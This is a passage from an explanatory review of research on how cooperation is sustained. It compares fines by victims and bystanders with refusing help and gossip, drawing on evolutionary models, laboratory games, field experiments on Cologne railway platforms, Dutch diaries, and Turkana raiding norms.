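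Reputation also influences whom players copy. Zhang and colleagues assume that people imitate neighbours with high earnings and good reputations, and most of their simulations weight the two equally. In the example above, a player who defects in all five groups saves 2.5 units. Fines in all five groups take away 1 unit, and the gap between the worst and best reputations is worth 1 more, so clustering has to make up the remaining 0.5. When reputation had more than about two thirds of the weight, everybody contributed even without fines. So some of the cooperation in this model comes from the assumption that people admire contributors enough to copy them even when it lowers their own earnings.

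### Bystanders who stay put

As shown earlier, bystanders have the least to gain from fining someone who cheats a stranger. In 2014, Patrick Roos, Michele Gelfand, Dana Nau and Ryan Carr examined whether a network could make up for this. *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2016) describes the model. Pairs of players choose whether to cooperate, and an uninvolved third player can pay 1 to take 3 from either of them. Some players always cooperate, some always defect, and others look at their neighbours' reputations for punishing and choose whichever option seems to have the higher payoff. Bystanders can fine defectors, cooperators, everyone or nobody, so the model allows antisocial punishment.

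The 1,000 players sit on small-world networks, in which most connections are local but a few reach far across the population. Roos and colleagues varied the strength of ties and the players' mobility. Ties are strong when each player has few neighbours and so meets each of them often. Mobility is the chance that a player swaps places with a randomly chosen player at the start of a generation.

Third-party punishment of defectors spread only when ties were strong and mobility was low. A calculation suggests why ties matter. If the bystander is always a randomly picked neighbour of the defector, and one of four neighbours punishes defectors, a defector expects to lose 0.75 per game. Defecting in a two-player public goods game with a contribution of 1 saves less than 0.5, so one punisher is enough to make a payoff-maximising neighbour cooperate. With 20 neighbours, the expected fine falls to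 0.15, and one punisher may not change anyone's behaviour.

Mobility matters because punishers must stay in place long enough to benefit from the cooperation they bring about. Clusters of punishers make the players around them cooperate, so they earn more and others copy them. If players keep swapping places, the benefit goes to whoever takes the punisher's position. De and colleagues conclude that third-party punishment in the model is ultimately not altruistic, because it signals to future partners that the punisher won't tolerate defection.

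The University of Maryland's *Crime and punishment* applies the prediction to a shopper who sees someone steal a pair of gloves. The shopper's decision to alert the manager may depend on whether the shop is a local one with familiar owners or in a city far from home. The model also fills part of a gap in the earlier argument about deterrence, because its bystanders gain from a reputation for punishing people who cheated others. But it assumes that everyone always knows their neighbours' reputations. Its players also can't refuse help, so the model can't show whether strong ties would favour fines over refusals.

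Moving can help punishers. Cong, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games*, let punishers choose between staying to fine defectors and leaving. When fines were expensive to impose, punishers survived best with a moderate tendency to move. The two results are compatible because a punisher who leaves a group of defectors saves the cost of fining them, whereas random swaps break up clusters of punishers.

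### Refusing help to neighbours

Fewer studies have examined withheld help on networks. Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, placed 400 people in a ring, where each could help only a fixed number of their nearest neighbours. Some always helped, some never did, and some refused to help people with bad reputations. Without the last group, almost no one cooperated, however many neighbours each person had. Because the ring by itself did not protect cooperators, it is a useful test of how much reputation can do alone.

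The result depended on how people judged refusals and whether they shared their opinions. When b was 15 times c and everyone shared one observer's judgment, both simple standing and stern judging produced nearly full cooperation in sparse and dense rings. When people formed their own opinions and misjudged 1% of acts, simple standing still worked. Stern judging produced only partial cooperation with two neighbours per person and failed with more.

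The network affected results most under image scoring, which counts every refusal against the refuser. With shared opinions, image scoring produced the most cooperation when people had about 64 neighbours, and none in the densest rings. In the sparser rings, clusters of three types of people replaced one another in a cycle. People who refused to help those with bad scores displaced defectors, people who always helped displaced the refusers, and defectors displaced the helpers.

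Simple standing seems to do better in these simulations than in Murase and Hilbe's proof, probably because the proof covers only populations in which everybody follows the norm. In the ring, people who follow simple standing often live alongside people who help everyone, and that mixture keeps defectors out.

A refusal leaves the punisher better off even without clusters, because it saves them c, but a fine seems to do so only with clusters or a reputation that brings later benefits. A grid might therefore help fines more than refusals. Sasaki and colleagues left that comparison to future work, and Wen and colleagues didn't make it, because both of their treatments use fines.

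## Compare the forecasts with laboratory experiments

In theory, victims have more reason than bystanders to fine a defector, and people who can refuse to help defectors will have little use for fines. Experimenters have tested both ideas with people playing for money.

### Victims against bystanders

In 2004 Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published a set of experiments with students in Zurich, one of which let only bystanders impose fines. Its 72 students played in groups of three. Two played a prisoner's dilemma in which each could keep 10 points or hand them to the other, who then received 30. The third was a bystander with 40 points, who could pay one point to take three from either player. Everybody played once and anonymously, so a bystander had nothing to gain from a fine, not even a reputation for being trustworthy.

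Forty-six percent of bystanders fined a player who had defected against a cooperator. Averaged over all bystanders, such a defector lost 10.06 points, almost exactly the 10 points saved by defecting. If both players had defected, each lost only 1.75 points. One bystander was therefore just about enough to deter a player who expected the other to cooperate, but a player who expected the other to defect still did better by defecting.

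Fehr and Fischbacher used this last case to test theories that bystanders fine people to bring down players who have more than they do. A fifth of the bystanders fined the two defectors, even though each bystander had 40 points and each defector had 25.

Another experiment, with 92 students, compared punishment by victims and by bystanders. One player had 100 points and decided how much to give to a recipient who had none. All the players then received 50 more points, and the recipients could spend theirs on fines at the same rate of three for one. The same recipients could fine the player who had divided money with them in one arrangement, as victims, and a player who had divided money with somebody else in the other, as bystanders. No two recipients could fine each other's partners, which ruled out an exchange of favours. The figures below for each arrangement come from the sessions in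 which students played it first.

| For every 10 points kept beyond an equal split | Victim can fine | Bystander can fine |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher spends | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Unfair player loses | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| Unfair player's net result | −3.6 | +3.8 |

Unfair behavior lost money when the victim could respond, but was still profitable when only a bystander could. *Third party punishment*, an online encyclopedia entry on doc.surf, reports the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma where victims and bystanders could fine defectors.

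This fits the forecast that victims are the more dependable punishers, but it compares one victim with one bystander. A defector usually has more bystanders than victims, so bystanders could punish more in total even if each punishes less. Two bystanders who each fined as much as the students did would together take 12.4 points for every 10 kept, which is enough to deter. The total depends on whether people fine as much when someone else could do it for them, and second-order free riding gives reason to doubt it. The Zurich experiment did not test this, because each unfair player faced a single bystander.

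### Fines beside a helping game

Milinski's group found in 2002 that people keep contributing to a public good when they may later need help from one another. Bettina Rockenbach and Milinski then examined whether people who can refuse to help those who don't contribute would still pay to fine them. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) reports that students at the University of Erfurt played 20 rounds in groups of eight, each choosing between two settings before every round. In one experiment, both settings let players build a reputation and refuse help to people who hadn't contributed, but only one also allowed fines. In a second experiment, neither setting let players build a reputation, and only one allowed fines.

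If refusing help sustains cooperation as well as fines do, without destroying money, people should choose the setting without fines and stay there. About 70% chose it at first, but over the following rounds more and more of them moved to the setting that combined reputation with fines, where contributions were highest.

Players in the combined setting fined about two thirds less than players who had fines alone, and they fined less and less as the game went on. But the free riders they did fine lost more than free riders in the setting with fines alone. Milinski had expected that fines might die out wherever reputation offered a cheaper way to discipline people, and calls their survival unexpected.

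The forecast was therefore partly right, since reputation replaced most of the fines. Some fines may have remained because players with a bad reputation, whom others already refuse to help, lose little more by free riding again, while a fine still lowers their earnings.

Because the players chose their own settings, people who were willing to contribute may have moved to the combined setting, expecting protection there. They would have raised its average contribution even if the fines did nothing. The Max Planck Society calls the combination "enormously efficient" because it had high contributions and fewer fines, but its players earned more than players with reputation alone only if the gains from the extra contributions outweighed the remaining fines.

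### Fines that change who wins

Ule and colleagues let bystanders choose between refusing help and fining, and tracked what each kind of player earned. The 140 participants played 100 rounds in 14 separate groups of ten. The computer repeatedly paired people at random as donor and recipient, and the donor saw the recipient's last three choices as a donor. Helping cost 200 to give 250, and fining cost 50 to take 250, the example values from the first section. In six of the groups, a fine took nothing from the recipient and only expressed disapproval.

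Participants helped about equally often in both versions, in 61% of choices when fines did harm and 60% when they didn't, but the highest-earning strategy differed. The researchers sorted participants by the strategy that best matched their choices over the first 90 rounds, leaving out the end of the game, when behaviour changed sharply. The table gives average earnings per round.

| Strategy | Harmless fines | Harmful fines |
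|---|---|---|
| Never helps | 23.7 | 6.2 |
| Helps only to repair own record | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Helps people who usually help | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Same, but excuses justified refusals | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Helps everyone | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Fines people who rarely help | Nobody did this | −5.4 |
| Same, but excuses justified refusals | Nobody did this | 6.4 |

Free riding was the best strategy when fines did no harm, but when they did, players who rewarded helpers and refused to help anyone else did better, although only 3.4% of all choices were fines. Donors mainly fined players who never helped, and did so in 12.8% of their encounters with them. Since a player is the recipient in half the rounds, fines at that rate reduce a free rider's earnings by about 16 units a round, which accounts for nearly all of the drop from 23.7 to 6.2.

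The results support the efficiency argument in one respect. Harmful fines reduced earnings without increasing help. Average earnings, weighted by the number of people who used each strategy, were about 14 a round with harmless fines and about 11 with harmful ones.

But the fines strongly affected which strategies would spread. Free riders would have multiplied without fines and dwindled with them. The people imposing the fines would also have dwindled, because they earned much less than people who merely refused to help. If the punishers disappeared, free riding would become the best strategy again. The earnings thus reproduce the second-order free-rider problem, but 100 rounds with fixed participants can't show how it would end.

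These rankings are based on few participants. Five never helped in the version with harmless fines, eight never helped in the version with harmful fines, and the group that lost money by fining had four members. When fines did harm, rewarders' advantage over free riders was only weakly significant (P = 0.068).

Refusing help didn't hold off free riders here, even though donors could see accurate records, partly because of the payoffs. Somebody who always helps and always receives help earns 25 units a round in this game. Somebody who never helps earns the same if others help them one time in five. The free riders earned 23.7, which implies that they received help in about 19% of their turns as recipients. People therefore refused them about four times in five, and free riding was still profitable. If help had been worth 500 instead of 250, a full cooperator would have earned 150 a round and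 a free rider with the same 19% only about 48. The experiment therefore shows that refusals failed when help was worth barely more than it cost.

### Gossip against fines

In a 2016 study comparing gossip with fines, Junhui Wu, Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange had 265 Americans, recruited online, play four rounds of a public goods game. They played in groups of four, with new partners in every round. Each player had 10 points per round, and the experimenters doubled the pot. Some players could write notes about their group mates, which those people's next partners would read. Some could spend up to five points on fining each group mate, who lost three points for every point spent. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither.

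The earnings in the table are totals over the four rounds. A player would earn 40 if nobody ever contributed and 80 if everybody always did.

| Available to players | Average total earnings |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3 |
| Gossip | 66.7 |
| Fines | 48.5 |
| Gossip and fines | 61.8 |

Players contributed 7.4 points a round when they could gossip and 6.4 when they couldn't, a marginally significant difference. Fines raised contributions from 6.6 to 7.2, but the increase was not significant, and any effect appeared in the last two rounds. People who could only fine ended up with significantly less than people who could neither fine nor gossip. Adding gossip to fines recovered most of that loss.

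Afterwards, all the players played a trust game without being able to gossip or fine. One player could send up to 10 points to another, the experimenters tripled the points sent, and the receiver decided how much to return. People who had been able to gossip sent 7.9 points on average and returned 40% of what they received, compared with 6.4 points and 32% for the rest. Whether players had been able to fine made no significant difference to either.

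These are the clearest laboratory results in favour of the efficiency argument, but they don't test withheld help, because there was no helping game in which people could refuse someone with a bad reputation. Gossip seems to have worked mainly because people expected others to hear about them. It was also free, whereas each point spent on a fine destroyed four. If writing a note had cost a point, gossip's advantage would have been smaller, and people might have written fewer notes. Some people never logged in or dropped out, so the experimenters filled their places using a standard strategy. Including those decisions in the analysis didn't change the results.

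### Larger groups

The models give different forecasts of whether reputation can work in large groups. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, the threat of losing help is about as strong in a group of 100 as in a small one, while in several other models cooperation becomes harder to sustain as groups grow. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, tested this with 1,132 people in the United States, in groups of 4, 20 or 40.

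Each person decided once whether to put 20 tokens into a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. Contributing all 20 therefore cost a net 12 tokens in a group of four and 19.2 in a group of 40. Some participants decided anonymously. Others knew that group members could later fine them three tokens for each token spent. A third set knew that group members would see their choice and then pick partners for another task, and that anyone nobody picked would be excluded from it.

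Both threats increased contributions. The prospect of partner choice multiplied the odds of contributing by 2.3 and the prospect of fines multiplied them by 1.7, which would raise a cooperation rate of 65% to about 81% and 76%, respectively. The difference wasn't statistically significant. It came closest to significance in the groups of 40, where 83% contributed under partner choice and 73% under fines. Neither threat's effect changed significantly with group size.

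Partner choice is similar to withheld help, since people punish a free rider by choosing other partners. The result suggests that this threat still works in a group of 40, even though contributing there costs more. But the participants decided only once, before learning what anyone else had done, so the experiment measured how people respond to the threat. It didn't test whether others would carry it out or how much everyone would earn as a result. In a real group of 40, people would also have to find out who had contributed, which models predict is difficult in large groups. The stakes were also tiny. Sixteen participants won a $2 bonus, an average of less than three cents a head, although everyone also received a dollar for taking part.

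### A Big Man in the room

Most of this evidence comes from students and online workers whose reputations last only as long as the session. In 2016 researchers published a test among the Teop, whose reputations last beyond the experiment. The Teop number fewer than 10,000 and live on Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea. Their communities rely on Big Men, respected leaders who settle disputes and know most people's business.

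The 272 participants, from eight villages, each played a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma with somebody from their own village or a neighbouring one. Each had 10 kina, the national currency, and could keep it or give it to the other player, who would then receive 20. In some sessions a Big Man from the participant's own village watched the decision. He was the only observer, because the experimenters and their assistants left the room. In other sessions players could spend up to 4 kina on fining each other, and each kina spent took five from the other player. Further sessions combined the Big Man with fines, and a smaller set brought in a Big Man from a different ethnic group.

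| Condition | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Nobody watches, no fines | 47% |
| Local Big Man watches | 64% |
| Outside Big Man watches | 41% |
| Fines | About 60% |
| Local Big Man and fines | About 60% |

Fines and the local Big Man produced nearly the same amount of cooperation, and the three conditions that used them did not differ significantly. Earnings, however, differed widely. Players in the sessions with fines alone spent 57% of the money they had for fining, about 2.3 kina each, which took another 11.4 kina from the other player. Fines thus destroyed nearly 14 kina per person, about ten times what the extra cooperation had added. People earned significantly more than in the baseline only in the sessions with the local Big Man alone.

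His presence also reduced spending on fines, from 57% to 45% of the available money. Reputation reduced the use of fines in Erfurt too, but the two studies support different conclusions about whether to keep fines at all. Among the Teop, people with both fines and reputation earned less than people with reputation alone or neither. In Erfurt, people with both contributed the most, and others came to join them.

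The Erfurt players had 20 rounds to learn who would be fined, and fines became rarer as they learned. The Teop played only one round, so their fines had no chance to change anyone's behaviour. They also fined cooperators heavily. About 60% of the players who cooperated lost money to fines, slightly more than the 55% in a similar study in Russia. The researchers think spite is the most likely motive, and mention the competitive local social life and a civil war that ended in 2001. Fines deter defection much less when cooperators are fined too.

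The Big Man's effect is evidence that reputation matters, but it doesn't show how. He couldn't refuse anyone help within the game, and participants may have cared about his authority or good opinion as much as about what he would tell the neighbours. The comparison with an outside Big Man was meant to test whether being watched is enough to raise cooperation. Cooperation was lower under an outsider, but with only 27 participants in those sessions, the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.14).

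### What the experimenters decided in advance

In most of these studies people earned less when they could fine others. This result depends heavily on how much a fine destroys and how much cooperation creates, which the experimenters chose, so it doesn't show that fining is wasteful in general. The last column of the table divides what a group loses when someone spends one unit on fines by what it gains when someone contributes one unit.

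| Experiment | Rounds | Taken per unit spent on fines | Group's gain per unit contributed | Extra units contributed needed to make up for one unit spent on fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gossip and fines | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Teop | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Ule and colleagues | 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 24 |

In the game that Ule and colleagues used, each unit spent on a fine had to lead to 24 more units spent on helping to keep average earnings from falling, so fines were very unlikely to raise them. In the Zurich experiment, this threshold was one-twelfth as high. Each study used only one ratio of fine to cost and one return on cooperation, so none of them can show how the result changes as these vary.

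Short games also bias the comparison against fines, because one or four rounds include most of the cost of fines but little of their benefit. Milinski cites a 2008 paper, *The long-run benefits of punishment*, as an exception to the usual losses. But longer games don't always favor punishment. In a 100-round experiment by Ule and colleagues, people helped no more often when bystanders could do harm than when they couldn't.

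A more serious limitation is that the experimenters gave participants accurate records of what others had done. In the models, fines are most useful when such information is missing. With Ule and colleagues' payoffs, the formulas of Ohtsuki and colleagues make fining the best stable outcome only if people get between 10% and about 14% of reputations wrong, and a computer that displays true choices keeps the game out of that range. Laboratory results in favour of reputation therefore confirm the efficiency argument where it is strongest, but leave the case for fines under poor information almost untested.

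The bystander role can also inflate punishment. In Zurich, bystanders received points and watched an injustice. Their only decision was then how much to take from whom, although the instructions used the neutral term "deduction points". Fehr and Fischbacher also had bystanders state in advance how much they would fine in every possible case. They acknowledge that this may dampen anger, but it also makes everybody consider a fine. In the experiment by Ule and colleagues, participants could refuse to help instead of fining. When they met somebody who never helped, they chose a fine about one time in eight, whereas almost half the Zurich bystanders fined a player who had exploited a cooperator. The games differ in other ways, so the extra option can't explain the whole gap. Still, people who could refuse mostly did, and it saved them 200 units each time.

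Bystanders may not be impartial even when they have no stake. In additional sessions among the Teop, a third person could fine players in the prisoner's dilemma. These bystanders fined cooperators as well as defectors, and imposed larger fines on players who had earned more.

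## Compare them with what people do outside the laboratory

Participants in the experiments above knew that they could punish, what it would cost them and how much harm it would do. Outside the laboratory, nobody sets these terms, and the target can retaliate. To find out what people do there, researchers have staged offences in front of strangers, asked people to keep diaries and studied communities that have no police.

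### Litter on a railway platform

*Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014) reports an experiment at the two busiest railway stations in Cologne, where passengers rarely meet the same stranger twice. An actor threw a paper coffee cup onto the platform in front of a passenger, and in some scenes dropped books shortly afterwards. The passenger could tell the litterer off, leave the books on the ground, do both or do neither. In other scenes, an actor who hadn't littered dropped the books, which showed how often people normally help a stranger.

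The same passenger can punish the litterer directly, by telling them off, or indirectly, by not helping them pick up their dropped books. Like everyone else on the platform, this passenger loses a little from the litter, so the experiment compares two ways of punishing rather than victims with bystanders.

In May 2015 the team returned to the stations and staged 404 more scenes for a study published in 2016, half with a coffee cup and half with a large paper bag of rubbish. The 2014 figures in the table come from *How do we punish norm violators?* (2014), a press release from the University of Cologne.

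| Share of passengers who | Cup (2014) | Cup (2016) | Bag of rubbish (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the litterer when no books fall | 17.0% | 18.6% | 21.0% |
| Confront the litterer when books fall | 6.8% | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| Help the litterer with the books | 18.6% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
| Help someone who hasn't littered | 39.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The 42.9% comes from the earlier study. It is probably the rate for actresses only, since all the actors in the later study were women.

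In the 2016 study, the rate of confrontation across both sizes of litter fell from 19.8% to 9.4% when passengers could also refuse to help the litterer pick up dropped books. This matches the prediction that people who can refuse help will have little need for costlier punishment. However, the books fell 10 to 15 seconds after the litter, so they may also have distracted some passengers who were about to speak.

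More passengers reacted to littering by withholding help than by confronting the litterer. About 20% confronted the litterer when that was the only option, whereas littering lowered the share who helped pick up dropped books by about 30 percentage points. But the litterer would have had trouble noticing the withheld help, because most people don't help a stranger with dropped books anyway. About two thirds of those who ignored the litterer's books would presumably have ignored anybody's. In the models, people know that they have lost b because of their reputation, but on the platform only a confrontation made it clear that people objected to the littering.

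The 2014 study also tested whether strangers reward people who punish. One actor littered, and a second told the litterer off and then dropped some books. NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment* reports that passengers helped the second actor no more often than they helped anyone else. A passenger who sees a stranger for half a minute has little need for a trustworthy partner, so the result doesn't rule out that people reward punishers they know.

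Passengers were nearly five times as likely to tell off a woman for littering as they were to tell off a man, and they punished men by not helping them. The researchers suggest that people thought a confrontation with a woman was less likely to escalate. If so, the 2016 study, which used only female actors, probably overstates how often people confront litterers. It also tested only passengers who were standing alone. On a crowded platform the rates might be even lower, because each person could leave the punishing to someone else (the second-order free-rider problem).

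Joël Berger and Debra Hevenstone found similar results in litter experiments in New York and Bern. According to the British Psychological Society, bystanders there punished litterers less often than laboratory participants punish offenders, and grumbled more often than they confronted anyone.

### Bigger offences, same response

Laboratory participants spend more to punish people who contribute much less than others than to punish those who contribute slightly less. If passengers had behaved the same way, the share who confronted the litterer would have risen from about 26% when the litter was a cup to about 58% when it was a bag. The actual share hardly changed, and neither did how harshly passengers spoke or how often they helped.

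They did notice the difference. In surveys at the same stations, people said the bag bothered them more and its owner deserved a stronger reprimand. *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?* likewise reports that people say they would punish severe offences more, both directly and indirectly. So what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do on a platform.

For confrontation, fear seems to explain the gap. Many people said that the litter bothered them but that they wouldn't intervene. Of these, 53.7% gave fear of retaliation as a reason when the litter was a cup and 67% when it was a bag. Refusing to help is different, because nobody in the survey said they would help a litterer out of fear. Most people had a fixed policy, and 90% of those who would refuse to help at least one of the two litterers would refuse both.

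A punishment that doesn't grow with the offence deters small offences but not large ones. Suppose players in the €1 game can hold back any part of their euro, and anyone who holds back anything loses 20 cents on average. Holding back 10 cents saves a player only 5 cents, which is less than the punishment, but holding back the whole euro saves 50 cents, which is more. Balafoutas and colleagues see their result as a reason why large societies need formal institutions such as courts.

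### Two weeks of other people's offences

Confrontation is less useful among strangers on a platform than among colleagues or relatives, because the strangers have no past or future together. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) covered the whole range of relationships. Every day for two weeks, 257 Dutch adults reported behaviour they considered immoral or improper and what they had done about it. They described 1,507 offences in total.

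Participants told someone else about the offence in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. In some cases they did more than one of these. When they were at the scene, and so could confront the offender, they did so in 42.6% of cases, about as often as they gossiped. Gossip was still the most common response in follow-up surveys one to two weeks later.

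Gossip gives others the information they need to refuse to help defectors, but it doesn't punish anyone by itself. Suzuki and Kimura's model predicted that people would stop supplying this information if doing so reduced their payoff at all. The Dutch participants were more willing to gossip than to respond in any other way, which suggests that they lose almost nothing by gossiping or gain something from it.

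Victims and onlookers felt equally inclined to punish, but victims acted on the feeling far more often, with nearly three times the odds of confronting the offender. Confrontation was rarest when one stranger wronged another, the situation that resembles third-party punishment in the laboratory. This supports the forecast that victims punish more dependably in person.

The table shows how three other features of an offence changed people's responses. The figures, calculated from the study's estimates, are changes in the odds for each additional point on a rating scale. The scales differ, so figures can be compared only within a row.

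| One point higher | Confront | Gossip | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the participant values the offender | +17% | −9% | −13% |
| How wrong the offence was | −14% | +26% | +28% |
| The participant's power relative to the offender | +62% | −16% | −15% |

People confronted offenders whose behaviour was worth changing, much as Krasnow's students punished partners they still wanted to deal with. They avoided and gossiped about offenders they didn't value. They were also less likely to confront someone more powerful than themselves and, in the diaries, someone who had done something very wrong. Retaliation is a greater danger in both cases. On the platform, confrontation didn't rise with the size of the offence.

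Anger was associated with harsher punishment of every kind, while disgust was associated specifically with indirect punishment. Molho and colleagues don't assume that people consciously weigh costs and benefits. Anger or disgust may lead people to respond to them without deliberating.

The diaries record only what participants chose to call an offence and how they said they responded. Two thirds of the participants were women. The diaries also don't show whether any of these responses changed the offender's behaviour.

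### Neighbours with real reputations

Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, combined experimental games with reputations that people had built up over years. They worked with 496 participants in four rural Colombian communities. Each participant saw photographs of the other adults in their community and marked those they considered especially generous or selfish.

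The participants then used the same photographs in three games, where they could give away coins, take coins set aside for other people, or pay 1,000 pesos to reduce someone's earnings by 4,000. They knew whom they were choosing, but nobody found out who had chosen them, so punishers did not risk retaliation or gain a reputation.

Even so, each participant paid to punish only about two people on average, and gave coins to about nine. In three of the communities, participants mostly punished people they considered selfish. The correlation between calling someone selfish and paying to punish that person was between 0.73 and 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. People whom the wider community considered selfish also received more punishment. In the fourth community, which had only 45 participants, punishment was too rare to show a pattern.

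In three of the communities, participants also gave less to people they considered selfish, but that link was much weaker, between −0.14 and −0.42. As with the dropped books, most people received nothing from any given neighbour, so a selfish person who received nothing didn't stand out.

Two results challenge models in which reputation rewards punishers. In one community, the people who punished most were generous in the giving game and took less from others. In two others, the punishers were not generous and took more, perhaps because poorer people used both taking and punishing to bring down wealthier neighbours. Punishing was therefore not a consistent sign of good character. Also, in two communities, the people many neighbours called generous were often the ones many others called selfish. Such disagreement creates the problem of private opinions, which can make cooperation sustained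 by refusing help unstable.

The study only measured correlations, so it can't show that a selfish reputation causes punishment. Real grudges between neighbours may cause both the reputation and the punishment. This could explain why participants tended to consider a neighbour selfish if that neighbour had secretly paid to punish them, although they couldn't have known about the punishment.

### Is costly punishment common at all?

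The Colombian participants still had money that they could use only to punish or to keep. The philosopher of social science Francesco Guala doubts that people punish this way very often when no experimenter gives them the option. In *Reciprocity*, Guala (2010) separates a narrow reading of punishment experiments, in which they measure motives such as anger at free riders, from a wide reading, in which they reproduce the process that keeps people cooperating in real life. He accepts the narrow reading but argues that field evidence for the wide one is missing. The published version, Guala (2012), appeared with replies from other researchers.

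The argument depends on what "costly" means. A punisher may lose more than they gain by punishing, or may only end up worse off than group members who don't punish. If the whole group shares the cost equally, no punisher ends up worse off than the others, so there is no second-order free-rider problem. Guala therefore asks whether individuals in small societies bear a cost to punish free riders, not just whether free riders suffer.

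Guala's main evidence is Polly Wiessner's study of 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi, a people of the Kalahari. Wiessner counted negative consequences for the punisher in 8% of the episodes, including the loss of a friendship or of a group member. Only 2% involved physical confrontation, and nobody was seriously hurt. None of the episodes that went badly for the punisher concerned sharing or economic free riding. In Guala's reading, punishers lost almost nothing in material terms.

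Other communities also have ways to punish at little risk or effort to the punisher. The Hadza of Tanzania told the anthropologist Frank Marlowe that they move away from lazy or stingy people. Among the Mbuti of central Congo, a hunter named Cephu secretly set his net in front of the others' nets to catch the first animals that fled. Several hunters criticised him behind his back, youngsters ridiculed him, and the camp called a meeting about his conduct, so no one had to confront him alone. In Detroit's Chaldean community, people reproach one another openly for minor matters such as not recycling but deal with serious ones through gossip, as in the Dutch diaries.

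The best counterexample comes from the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. Raids resemble a public goods game with high stakes. Several hundred men take part, each has about a 1% chance of dying, and a man who hangs back can still benefit from the group's success. *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011) describes how Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd interviewed 118 men and examined 88 recent raids. At least one man deserted before the fighting in 43% of the raids, and at least one behaved badly enough during it to deserve punishment in 45%. The community might fine such men, or tie them to a tree and beat them.

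This is material punishment of free riders without a state, on a large scale, among men who are mostly neither relatives nor everyday companions. That contradicts the strongest version of Guala's claim, but it doesn't settle whether the punishment is costly. *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society* (Mathew 2017) explains that a man's age mates, who were born within four to seven years of one another and herd and raid together, carry out the punishment as a group. When a dozen friends beat a man together, the cost to each of them is low, so the case is compatible with Guala's view that groups survive by keeping the cost of punishment low. Some of those age mates were also on the raid, so they are victims of the free riding as well as bystanders.

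The interviews also can't show how many men would join if cowards went unpunished. Elsewhere, men often raid without the threat of punishment. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that in the most common pattern of small-scale warfare, nobody compels men to join a raid, they can drop out beforehand, and those who succeed gain status or goods. The Turkana show that people can sustain punishment without a state, but it is unclear how many other societies have done so.

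Mathew then asked Turkana adults to judge imaginary warriors who had seen someone behave like a coward. The adults disapproved of a warrior who let the coward off much more than of one who punished him appropriately. Many models assume this disapproval of second-order free riders, though experimenters have struggled to find it. But respondents disapproved even more of excessive punishment and of punishing an innocent man. They also thought it wrong for a man to punish alone without consulting others, however guilty the target.

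Students in rich countries often dislike punishers of any sort. Eriksson, Andersson and Strimling (2016), in *Moderators of the disapproval of peer punishment*, suggest this is because punishers seem aggressive. Mathew's explanation is that people who grow up with police and courts have lost the norms for telling responsible punishers from bullies. If so, the students in Li and Mifune's study may have been judging an act that their society leaves to officials. Even among the Turkana, Mathew found no report of anyone directly punishing a man for failing to punish. Milder consequences, such as refusing to help him, may have been enough, but she recorded people's attitudes, not what they did afterwards.

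### What retaliation adds to the bill

In most of the models in earlier sections, a punisher loses α and faces no further consequences. The field evidence suggests that possible retaliation by the offender is often the larger part of the burden. Molho and Wu add that the offender's allies may retaliate too.

In the few experiments that let people punish their punishers, about a quarter of punishments provoked revenge, according to Guala. Contributions then fell to about the level of games without punishment, and total earnings were among the lowest in any public goods experiment.

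Revenge makes punishment harder to sustain in the models. Suppose one in four people who are fined pays α to fine the punisher back, and the exchange stops there. In the €1 game with fines of €3, each fine then costs the punisher an average of €1.75 instead of €1. The offender loses an average of €3.25 instead of €3, because taking revenge also costs money. Punishers must make up 38% of the population to earn more than defectors, compared with 29% without revenge. In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, with b at 4, potential helpers have to recognise a punisher at least 30% of the time instead of 20%.

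The case for fining people of bad reputation weakens more. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' example, fining was the best stable outcome only in a narrow range of error rates. If people take revenge one time in four, each fine destroys an average of 3.125 units instead of 2.5, and that range disappears. It exists only if fewer than one in five people take revenge. Refusing help avoids this problem if people don't take revenge for refusals, and the Cologne survey suggests they don't.

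Assuming a constant rate of revenge favors fines. People in Cologne expected more danger from the worse offender, and the Dutch participants confronted powerful offenders less often. Punishing therefore seems to be riskiest when the defector does the most damage, and a model with a single value of α for everyone leaves this out.

The Turkana reduce the risk of revenge against punishers in two ways. They punish as a group, which makes revenge harder, and they disapprove of a man who takes revenge for a punishment he deserved. They are more forgiving of a man who hits back after an undeserved beating, so the norm protects punishers only when others agree the punishment was fair.
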